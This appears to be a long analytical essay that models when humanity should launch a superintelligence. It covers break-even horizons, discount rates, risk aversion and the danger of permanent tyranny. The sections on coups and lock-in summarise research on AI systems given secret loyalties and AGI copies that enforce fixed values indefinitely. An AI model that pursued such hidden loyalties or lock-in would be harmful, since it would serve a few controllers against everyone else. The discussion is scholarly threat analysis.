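| 10% | 191 | 747 | 2,401 | 2,408 |

Once f is well above h, raising it further makes little difference. At worst, a partial exit ends in certain catastrophe, which makes the whole gamble equivalent to a one-time risk of 1 − (1 − r)q. For r = 10% and q = 50%, that risk is 55%, and the gamble breaks even after about 799 years. Anyone who expects partial exits to be very dangerous can use this worst-case figure without estimating f exactly.

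People who survived a failed exit might also try again. If they could do so immediately, with the same chances, they would repeat the gamble until they were either safe or dead. Their chance of ending up safe would be 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. The break-even horizon would be 201 years whatever the value of f, because nobody would stay in the partial exit for long.

The second attempt would probably be less likely to succeed, though. Suppose people first thought q was equally likely to be 90% or 10%. A partial exit is nine times as likely if q is 10%, so after seeing one they should lower their average estimate of q from 50% to 18%. Rivals with their own superintelligences might also prevent another attempt.

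### Counting a permanent bad regime

So far r has included the chance of a permanent tyranny. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of permanent tyranny and an 85% chance of perfect safety. If the tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, the one-time risk is 15%, and the break-even horizon rises from 105 years to about 163.

Some people would think a permanent tyranny worse than extinction. We can allow for this by scoring a world that is free and alive in year T as 1, an extinct world as 0, and a world under tyranny as −v. If a tyranny is as bad as the secure state is good, v is 1 and the gamble breaks even after about 223 years. The table gives the break-even horizon for other values of v, with the chance of extinction fixed at 10%.

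| How bad the tyranny is | 1% chance of tyranny | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as extinction (v = 0) | 117 | 163 | 223 |
| as bad as safety is good (v = 1) | 128 | 223 | 357 |
| five times as bad (v = 5) | 174 | 511 | 1,204 |
| ten times as bad (v = 10) | 236 | 1,050 | never |

The gamble's average score is below zero in the bottom right cell. If extinction is the only way a hold can end, holding never scores below zero, so it is better than the gamble over any horizon.

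These horizons apply when avoiding extinction and tyranny always leads to safety. If it does so only half the time, and the risk otherwise returns to 0.1% a year, the gamble with a 5% chance of tyranny breaks even after about 302 years when v is 0 and 427 years when v is 1.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to set v above zero. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely than an average person to do terrible things with absolute power, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

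He also doubts that extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of one day settling the region. A permanent tyranny that spread through space could keep such successors out, which would make it worse than extinction for anyone who cares about those successors.

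But not every permanent regime would be terrible. In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes regimes that a small group enforces on everyone else, those that nobody wants but people cannot coordinate to leave, and those that most people want although they fall far short of what humanity could have had. People under the last kind might be fairly content. If such a world were worth half as much as a free one, a 5% chance of it would lengthen the break-even horizon only from 105 years to 134.

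### How a few people could take control

Dictators have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. Developers could give systems secret loyalties that persist after a government starts using them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

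A company could also become a government without intending to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) might grow into a de facto world government. A private company would by default build its AGI to serve its chief executive or its own governance structure. A chief executive with an AGI could outwit the board or ignore it, and company boards were not designed to restrain political power. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers a government-led project. But a head of government who controlled an AGI could use it to stay in office.

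Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Introducing an interview with her, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes her view that laws and elections might continue on paper but stop having much effect, because the powerful would no longer need other people to carry out even the largest projects. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that once AI systems run the economy, the government and the military, the goals their builders chose for them would shape the future more than anything else.

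A human tyranny of this kind needs AI that reliably obeys somebody. Safety research that helps developers control their systems therefore lowers the risk of extinction, but it may raise the risk of tyranny. This weakens the case for waiting, because even very good technical research might never bring the one-time risk, r, close to zero. If research cannot reduce a 5% chance of tyranny, it cannot bring r below 5%. Waiting would reduce this danger only if people used the time to develop laws and institutions that stop anyone from taking sole control of the systems.

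### How long such a regime could last

MacAskill considers the objection that history has always been in flux, since no regime has come close to lasting forever. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Rulers have lost control because they died, because they could not choose their successors' values, and because inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

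*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest version of this argument. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power writes down the constitution it wants to preserve, trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and puts that AGI in command of the machines that do the work of soldiers and police. Engineers store copies of the AGI in several places. After the working systems have learned and changed for years, the government reloads an original copy to check whether they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court.

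Storing the copies is the easy part. Suppose a government keeps copies at five sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and engineers replace any lost copy before the next year begins. The chance of losing all five in the same year is then one in ten billion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions built on AGI could probably pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years.

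MacAskill describes other ways for values to persist. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design future people and AI systems to support the regime, which would leave no rebels to watch for. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a simpler method, in which a regime saves one perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of it.

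A ruler would not need all this at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasted ten years, its chance of surviving 1,270 years would be about one in 650,000. If each period were twice as long as the last, 1,270 years would span only seven periods, and the chance would be 48%. The chance of lasting over a million years would be about 17%.

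MacAskill does not treat permanence as certain. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the present variation in how good the long-term future might be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky expresses more doubt in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century, partly because it could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He calls the claim about stability a weak point in his argument and his treatment of it hand-wavy. At the time he could cite only informal notes by Riedel, who later made the case at length with Finnveden and Shulman.

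The argument that AI could make a tyranny permanent is strongest on whether a machine can preserve a goal exactly. It is far less clear whether a regime could enforce that goal against intelligent opponents for a million years, because nobody can test it. If the tyranny has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and the people it ruled then return to a yearly risk of 0.1%, a 5% chance of tyranny moves the break-even horizon only to about 124 years, instead of the 163 years for a permanent tyranny.

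Someone who doubts that AI could sustain a tyranny should also doubt some routes to the secure state, such as Shulman's treaties, which would rely on AI enforcement. If AI police can keep the peace for a million years, they can probably keep a dictator in power for as long. This doubt applies much less to protecting people from disease with barriers and sterilisation, because that doesn't require anyone to be impossible to remove.

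### Keeping the gamble available

People can hold this year and still launch next year, but they cannot go back to holding after they launch. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it comes from what people might learn before they have to choose.

Suppose r is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and ten years of research would reveal which. Suppose also that the yearly risk of holding is 0.1% and that a successful launch leads to perfect safety. The table gives the chance of survival for three plans.

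| Horizon | Launch now | Hold throughout | Hold for ten years, learn r, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 90% | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| 150 years | 90% | 86.1% | 92.5% |
| 300 years | 90% | 74.1% | 89.1% |

Over 50 or 150 years, people should launch if they learn that r is 0% and keep holding if they learn that it is 20%. Over 300 years, holding is so dangerous that they should launch even if r is 20%. Waiting ten years to learn r would then add risk without changing their decision. In this example, waiting to learn r is better than launching now for horizons shorter than about 211 years.

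Option value is highest when the irreversible outcomes are both bad and uncertain. People could not learn from research on r alone whether a launch would lead to a partial exit or a tyranny, so they would also have to study who would control the system and what that person could do with it. They could use the same ten years to test whether courts, legislatures and rival states can inspect the systems.

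Bostrom points out that safety tests are useful only if the people who decide on the launch are willing and able to act on the results. Their choice also has to remain open. A government that cannot stop a rival from launching loses that choice once the rival launches.

### When the hold becomes permanent

Supporters of the gamble can reply that a strictly enforced hold may also be irreversible. To stop every secret project, governments need inspectors, intelligence services and perhaps widespread surveillance. Bostrom warns that the controls built to enforce a pause could push the future toward totalitarianism. MacAskill expects governments to introduce surveillance during rapid AI progress, partly to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with engineered viruses, and notes that it would also help them stay in power. A ten-year emergency measure could therefore be the first step toward lock-in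 escape velocity.

Bostrom compares several kinds of pause. When a leading company delays its own launch, it creates no new authority and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so the pause is unlikely to become permanent. However, it may last only a few months. A national moratorium can last much longer. If it exempts military work, AI development may move into the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can see it and leaders could more easily use it to seize power.

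An international ban without such exemptions would reduce that danger, but no country could continue development if the ban became a mistake. With looser enforcement, the work might continue only in secret or in the least cooperative states. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

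A ban could also become permanent without anyone seizing power. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Officials might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived. Even perfectly consistent officials could do this if those in charge were always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would gain personally from waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant government or an international body with wide discretion might never launch.

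People could live well under a permanent ban on superintelligence, and such a ban is not a tyranny. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of what humanity could achieve requires superintelligence. This question would matter most to people who think the yearly risk will never fall far enough without a permanent ban.

The yearly risk of holding, h, should include the danger that enforcement turns into tyranny. Suppose holding has a 0.05% chance each year of leading to permanent tyranny, plus a 0.1% risk from everything else, for a total of 0.15%. The launch in the earlier example, with its 10% chance of extinction and 5% chance of tyranny, then breaks even after about 108 years instead of 163. The chance of tyranny from holding alone reaches 5% in about a century.

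With these figures, the horizon stays at 108 years however bad one thinks tyranny is. Tyranny accounts for a third of the gamble's risk and a third of the hold's, so a higher v makes both options worse in the same proportion. A greater fear of tyranny would favour the hold if tyranny made up a larger share of the risk from launching than from holding, and the gamble if it made up a smaller share.

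The share depends partly on what the enforcers watch. Inspectors can find the large collections of chips that Scher and colleagues want to monitor without watching ordinary people. The ban on algorithm research is more worrying, because researchers can work on algorithms with a laptop or a whiteboard. If that ban failed, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and eventually the ones in people's homes.

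## How far ahead to look, and whose lives count

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the gamble because they have different aims. One person may want humanity to be alive in a certain year, another may want it to survive for as many years as possible, and a third may care less about later years than earlier ones. The table applies these aims to the running example, in which a 10% one-time risk leads to perfect safety and holding carries a 0.1% yearly risk.

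| Aim | Hold | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity alive in 50 years | 95.1% | 90% | Hold |
| Humanity alive in 150 years | 86.1% | 90% | Gamble |
| Expected years of civilisation in the next 150 | 139 | 135 | Hold |
| Expected years of civilisation in the next 300 | 259 | 270 | Gamble |
| All future years, discounted at 0.5% a year | 167 | 180 | Gamble |
| All future years, discounted at 1.5% a year | 62.5 | 60 | Hold |

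Holding gives more expected years over a 150-year period because a failed gamble loses all of them, while a failed hold usually loses only some. Caring only about who is alive in year 150 is hard to defend, since nobody has a reason to care about that year and ignore the one before it. Counting expected years avoids this problem but still needs a cut-off date. A discount rate replaces the cut-off by gradually giving later years less weight.

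### Discounting later years

Suppose a year of civilisation is worth 1 today and its worth falls at a rate d. Under the hold, humanity reaches year t with probability exp(−ht), and that year then counts for exp(−dt). Adding up all future years gives 1/(h + d). After a successful gamble the sum is 1/(s + d), so the gamble is better if

(1 − r)/(s + d) > 1/(h + d),

which is the same as

r < 1 − (s + d)/(h + d).

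The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking when the secure state is perfectly safe (s = 0).

| Discount rate d | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 17% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 6.3% | 40% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 25% |

Discounting favours the hold because the gamble's risk comes at once and counts in full, while its benefit, avoiding a small yearly risk, is spread over centuries that count for little. At a 3% discount rate, an endless safe future is worth about as much as 33 years at today's value, and holding at a 0.1% yearly risk loses only about 3% of that. If the secure state still carried a yearly risk of 0.05%, every limit in the middle column would be half as high.

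The 10% gamble is worth taking only at discount rates below 0.9%, so the reason for discounting matters. Some economists discount the future by about 0.1% a year only because humanity might not survive. The yearly risk h already covers that danger, and counting it again in d would cut the tolerable risk from 100% to 50%. The remaining reason to discount is a preference for earlier welfare simply because it is earlier. At 1.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 1,800 deaths in 500 years, and at 3% as much as 3.3 million. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, commonly reject this preference, as Bostrom (2003) noted in *Astronomical Waste*. It is easier to accept from someone deciding about their own later years than from a government deciding for people born in 500 years.

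### When life after the gamble is much better

Suppose each year in the secure state is worth Q times as much as a year under the hold. The limit becomes

r < 1 − (s + d)/(Q(h + d)).

With a yearly risk h of 0.1% and a discount rate of 3%, the highest one-time risk worth taking rises from 3.2% to 52% if life afterward is twice as good, and to 90% if it is ten times as good. Someone who discounts heavily gives little weight to the distant future, so improving life matters far more to them than making the future last longer.

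A higher discount rate still lowers the limit whenever the choice is between launching now and never launching. It can have the opposite effect when people can choose the date. If research lowers r at a rate k, then Bostrom's formula, applied to humanity instead of individuals, gives the highest risk worth taking as

r* = (h + d − (s + d)/Q)/(h + d + k).

This rises with d if k(Q − 1) is larger than h − s, because a delay postpones the better life, and impatient people mind that more. The table shows the best waiting time, assuming that a launch today carries a 20% risk, research lowers that risk by a fifth each year, and h is 0.1%.

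| Life in the secure state | no discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| as good as now | 17.0 years | 17.6 years |
| twice as good | 17.0 years | 5.2 years |
| ten times as good | 17.0 years | 2.7 years |

Without discounting, the amount that superintelligence would improve life doesn't affect how long to wait, because an endless future outweighs anything that happens in the years before it. If the future is discounted, an improvement of even half a percent is enough to bring the launch forward. A government that discounted the future and expected superintelligence to make life much better would therefore have a reason to hurry that is unrelated to safety.

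### What one percentage point of safety is worth

Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might be born later. The table shows how long a delay would be justified if it lowered the one-time risk from 10% to 9%.

| Whose lives count | Cost of waiting | Longest delay worth accepting |
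|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% yearly risk of dying | about 5 months |
| All generations, h = 0.1% | extinction during the wait | 11 years |
| All generations, natural risk only | extinction during the wait | 11,000 years |
| All generations, no risk during the wait | lost time only | over 10 million years |

For people now alive, the delay becomes about 20 months if we use the actual yearly death rate of 0.75% instead of Bostrom's 2.5%. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths do not shorten humanity's future, so the main risk of waiting is that everyone dies before the launch.

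People alive today also have conflicting interests, which the average does not show. A healthy person in their early twenties already has the low risk of dying that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so a launch would not make them safer until they start to age. Someone with ten years left to live should accept a one-time risk of up to 31% immediately, even if research would lower it by a fifth within a year. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would also bring the launch forward.

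Bostrom considers one view that has the opposite implication, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. On this view, the young would lose the most from a failed launch and the old would gain little from a successful one. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

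### *Astronomical Waste*

The last row of the table comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that each could support 10 billion people. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean the loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives. If people could run minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

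Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the largest total of good lives should put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change when they settle them only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk.

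The 10-million-year figure counts only the time lost by waiting. Waiting that long at a yearly risk of 0.1% would make extinction almost certain, so the impersonal view recommends a delay of years or centuries, depending on h. The view also doesn't support holding forever at a constant yearly risk, because even a very dangerous gamble is eventually better than continuing to hold.

In the same paper he considered the view that only people who already exist count. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which he judged a great disaster but comparable to poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them could live that long, people alive today have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they are still alive when the technology arrives. People who hold this view must therefore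 weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off, so it does not contradict the earlier one.

Bostrom also explained in 2003 why this view leaves out people not yet born. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so our choice affects which people will exist, and no particular future person is better or worse off as a result. But about two billion people not yet born would be alive at a launch 17 years from now and would face the one-time risk like everyone else, and Bostrom's calculation gives them no weight.

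Bostrom originally meant to analyse the best launch date from the impersonal standpoint as well. In a preface to the LessWrong version, he wrote that this work "might never get done", and no such paper seems to have followed. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* comes closest to that analysis. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for people who value only their own survival to accept more. A new safety technique could therefore increase the danger by persuading such people to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too risky.

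Some critics of delay argue that the impersonal view counts less strongly against the gamble than it seems to. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone and then built its own civilisation, the universe would still contain intelligent beings, and their lives might be worth living. If such a civilisation were worth half as much as a human one, a 10% risk of it would count as a 5% risk of losing everything. But nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences at all, so this is a weak reason to accept a higher risk, and it does not lessen the harm to the people who would die.

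### Thorstad's simple model

The 10-million-year figure assumes that the survivors have about a billion years ahead of them. Thorstad examines what follows if they don't, using a model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of civilisation has the same value, v, and carries the same risk. Taking a century as the unit of time, so that h is the risk per century, the future is worth

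v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v(1 − h)/h.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is nearly a thousand.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting any later century. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × h. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus everything that follows, which comes to v/h. The gain is therefore

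f × h × v/h = f × v.

The risk h has cancelled out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also shortens humanity's expected future afterwards. Even removing this century's risk gains only one more century. A reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 50 years when the risk is 2% per century, but only five when it is 20%.

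Thorstad finds that more optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and fifty times that value when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

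The limit applies to actions that leave later risks unchanged, so it does not apply to a gamble that fully ends the danger, but it does apply to a partial exit. Lowering r by one percentage point would gain 10 million expected years if survivors of the launch were safe for a billion years, but only ten if they returned to a yearly risk of 0.1%.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to another of Bostrom's claims. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below two in a million, about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20%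 that many writers estimate for this century. Raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point would therefore require an enormous reduction in risk, sustained through centuries that people today can barely influence.

Thorstad also objects to counting one danger while ignoring the others. One study estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% would save years of life at $18 to $50 each, on one of its three models. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost on that model rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because many of the people saved from a pandemic would not have descendants for long. The same objection applies to building a superintelligence mainly to stop engineered viruses, unless it would also prevent wars and other disasters.

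Critics reply that AI risk should not be treated as constant, because much of it is transition risk. One critic also thinks there is a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's survival for good. Even a 5% chance of a billion safe years would make one percentage point of r worth half a million expected years.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

The person-affecting view has its own difficulty. In a footnote to his 97% threshold, Bostrom notes that r can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A reader of the paper pointed out that killing a random 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400-year lives would produce the same average lifespan as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. In a model based only on averages, the two are therefore equally good.

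Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. The critic argues that the launch is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the killing would leave about 240 million people to have children, while the launch would probably leave nobody. So anyone who accepts the launch should either accept the killing or admit to not caring at all whether humanity continues.

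Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching at a 97% risk raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. Choosing victims at random would also give people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes.

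The point about killing is weaker than it looks, because launching a superintelligence is also an act, and people would do it knowing the danger. The point about equality is awkward, because it favours the launch only if it is better for everyone to be dead than for some to survive. Bostrom's strongest answer is that the model was never a recommendation. But the critic notes that the same comparison applies to his more complex models, with lower percentages. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%. In the running example, the risk at the best launch date is 9.8%, which corresponds to killing about 800 million people.

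Not every risk to everyone is as bad as a massacre. People accept vaccines that kill roughly one recipient in a million, because each person can expect to benefit and is free to refuse. But the objection does show that a higher average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

### What living people want

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out living people's wishes about what happens after they die. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He thinks grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who would hurry for their parents' sake. Haggstrom guesses, without citing a survey, that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

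In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom answered that governments give little weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. His older papers on future generations are therefore even further from how societies make decisions. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

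Even a moderate concern for humanity's future delays the best launch date. If launching today carries a 20% risk and each year of waiting cuts that risk by a fifth, people without this concern should wait 3.2 years. People who value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives should wait about 6 years, until the risk is 5%. Those who value it ten times as much should wait about 13 years, until the risk is about 1%.

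## What aversion to risk changes

If the only thing that counts is whether humanity survives to year T, caution doesn't change which option is better. This applies even to people who think the break-even formula is not cautious enough and would refuse a 10% gamble at any horizon. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of survival has to rank the options by that chance, however much they fear extinction. In the running example, the chance of surviving 150 years is 90% with the gamble and 86.1% with the hold. A very cautious person might treat these chances as if they were 81% and 74%, but the gamble would still be ahead.

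Both options can end in catastrophe, so a stronger fear of catastrophe makes both look worse. Someone who judged each option only by its worst possible outcome couldn't choose between them, because extinction is possible under both.

Risk aversion matters once outcomes differ in degree. People may live for forty years or a thousand, become slightly or enormously richer, and end up free or under a tyranny.

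### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Expected utility, the standard rule, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a reasonable person may also care about how the outcomes are spread. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well.

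Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* illustrates this kind of caution with a birdwatcher. She is sure to see 10 new species at one reserve, while at another she has a 60% chance of seeing 20 and a 40% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher average, 12 species, but many people would choose the first. Suppose she gives a chance p the weight w(p) = p². The worst outcome at the second reserve is 0 species, and the possible improvement of 20 gets a weight of 0.6², or 0.36. That makes the second reserve worth 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 species to her, less than the 10 she is sure to see at the first, so she goes to the first.

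With more than two outcomes, ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, the value of an option is

u(x₁) + w(p₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + w(p₃) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …,

where u is the value of an outcome and pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people choose between 40 more years of life and a launch that gives them 1,400 years if it succeeds. With w(p) = p², the launch is better if

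(1 − r)² × 1,400 > 40,

so the highest one-time risk worth taking falls from about 97% to about 83%. The table also gives the limit for a more cautious person, and for a launch that adds only twenty years.

| Weight w(p) | 1,400 years after success | 60 years after success |
|---|---|---|
| p (no risk aversion) | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| p² | 83.1% | 18.4% |
| p³ | 69.4% | 12.6% |

These figures treat 40 and 1,400 years as known lifespans. With a constant yearly risk of dying, lifetimes vary widely around these averages, but the limits stay the same because the weighting lowers the value of both uncertain lifetimes in the same proportion. Someone would need a weight of about p⁵ to bring the 1,400-year limit down to 50%. Bostrom also considers another kind of risk aversion, in which extra years gradually lose value, but it lowers the 1,400-year limit only to about 93%.

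Risk weighting has almost no effect on when to launch. If launching today carries a 20% risk and research cuts that risk by a fifth each year, people now alive should wait 3.2 years without risk weighting and about five days longer with w(p) = p². A cautious person is more afraid of the launch, but also more afraid of dying before it. With 1,400 years at stake, almost all that matters is whether one reaches the long life, so this choice is very close to the one with two outcomes.

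For humanity as a whole, the effect of risk aversion depends on what the gamble offers. Someone who wants to maximise humanity's expected years should prefer the 10% gamble once the cut-off date is more than about 215 years away. With w(p) = p², the threshold rises only to about 219 years, because squaring the chance of survival roughly doubles both the one-time risk and the yearly risk. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking when the yearly risk is 0.1% and the secure state is perfectly safe.

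| Life in the secure state | Discount rate | No risk aversion | w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| as good as now | 0.1% | 50% | 42% |
| as good as now | 0.5% | 17% | 15% |
| twice as good | 3% | 52% | 32% |
| ten times as good | 3% | 90% | 69% |

In the lower two rows, people gamble mainly to get a better life, and the hold is a fairly safe way to keep what they have. Risk weighting therefore favours the hold, as in the birdwatcher's choice. In the upper rows, people gamble to escape a yearly danger, so caution counts against both options and the limit moves much less.

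The possibility of permanent tyranny also makes risk weighting favour the hold. Suppose again that a launch has a 10% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of permanent tyranny and an 85% chance of perfect safety, while the hold can end only in extinction. The table gives the break-even horizon in years.

| How bad the tyranny is | No risk aversion | w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| as bad as extinction | 163 | 163 |
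| as bad as safety is good | 223 | 235 |
| five times as bad | 511 | 724 |
| ten times as bad | 1,050 | never |

The top row has only two kinds of outcome, so risk aversion doesn't change the horizon. In the rows below, tyranny is the worst outcome, and risk weighting makes it count for nearly twice its probability. This favors the hold, but the advantage would disappear if the hold were as likely as the launch to end in tyranny.

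### When survival itself is the gamble

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that an effort to secure a long happy future usually also raises the chance, by a smaller amount, of a long miserable one that would be worse than extinction. Someone who maximises expected utility can accept that, but someone who gives more weight to bad outcomes may not.

Suppose a happy future counts as 1, extinction as 0 and a miserable future as −1, and humanity has a 30% chance of misery if it survives. The expected value of survival is 0.4, so survival is better than extinction. A cautious person who uses the weighting w(p) = p² starts from the worst outcome, −1, and adds the improvement of 2 from misery to happiness, multiplied by 0.7². The result is −0.02, so this person would slightly prefer extinction. If misery were ten times as bad as happiness is good, a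 5% chance of misery would be enough for them to prefer extinction.

In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, drawing on Buchak's view that when we choose for other people, we should by default assume they are cautious. Under such a rule, the argument for protecting humanity's long future can become an argument for hastening extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the moral assumptions behind this result, and in one version of the paper remains agnostic about what to conclude.

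For anyone who did accept it, the chance of survival would no longer be a reason to prefer either option. They would compare the gamble and the hold mainly by how likely each is to lead to lasting misery. They might favour the hold if they feared what an AI-enabled dictator could do, or the gamble if they expected a long hold to turn into a police state.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply published in the same journal, raises several objections to the argument. It disputes that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. It also argues that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. Whether a society gambles or holds, it might raise descendants who share its attitude to risk and are glad of its choice, so we can't settle the choice by asking what future people would want. The last objection, and the most useful in practice,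 is that even a very cautious person could work to make a miserable future less likely instead of preventing the future altogether.

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* raises a related difficulty for Buchak's default. The default is easiest to apply when the same people exist whatever we choose, because we can ask how each person's prospects look from a cautious point of view. But a person who will exist only if the launch succeeds has no prospects if it fails. According to the paper, nobody has found a way to combine people's interests that respects their attitudes to risk and still works when our choice affects who exists.

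A commenter on the forum post *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* notes that Buchak's rule is only one way to explain the birdwatcher's choice. She might, for instance, feel disappointed after a day without birds. That would make the empty trip worse, and ordinary expected utility would then explain why she avoids it. But nobody would be left to feel disappointed after an extinction, so our everyday caution may be reasonable without being a guide to how cautious we should be about the survival of the species.

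### What wealth is worth compared with survival

Economists usually model aversion to risk by assuming that extra consumption adds less to well-being the more a person already has. A second car adds less to most people's lives than the first, and for the same reason they won't stake what they have on an even chance of doubling it. As before, let η measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being stays below a fixed limit however much consumption grows.

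Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this idea to ask how much existential risk faster growth would justify. He scores death as zero and sets the scale with the amount that Americans implicitly pay to avoid dying. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, which is six times average consumption. If η is 2, a year at today's consumption then scores 6, and a year at c times today's consumption scores

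7 − 1/c.

Doubling everyone's consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. A person who would otherwise live at today's level should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for infinite consumption.

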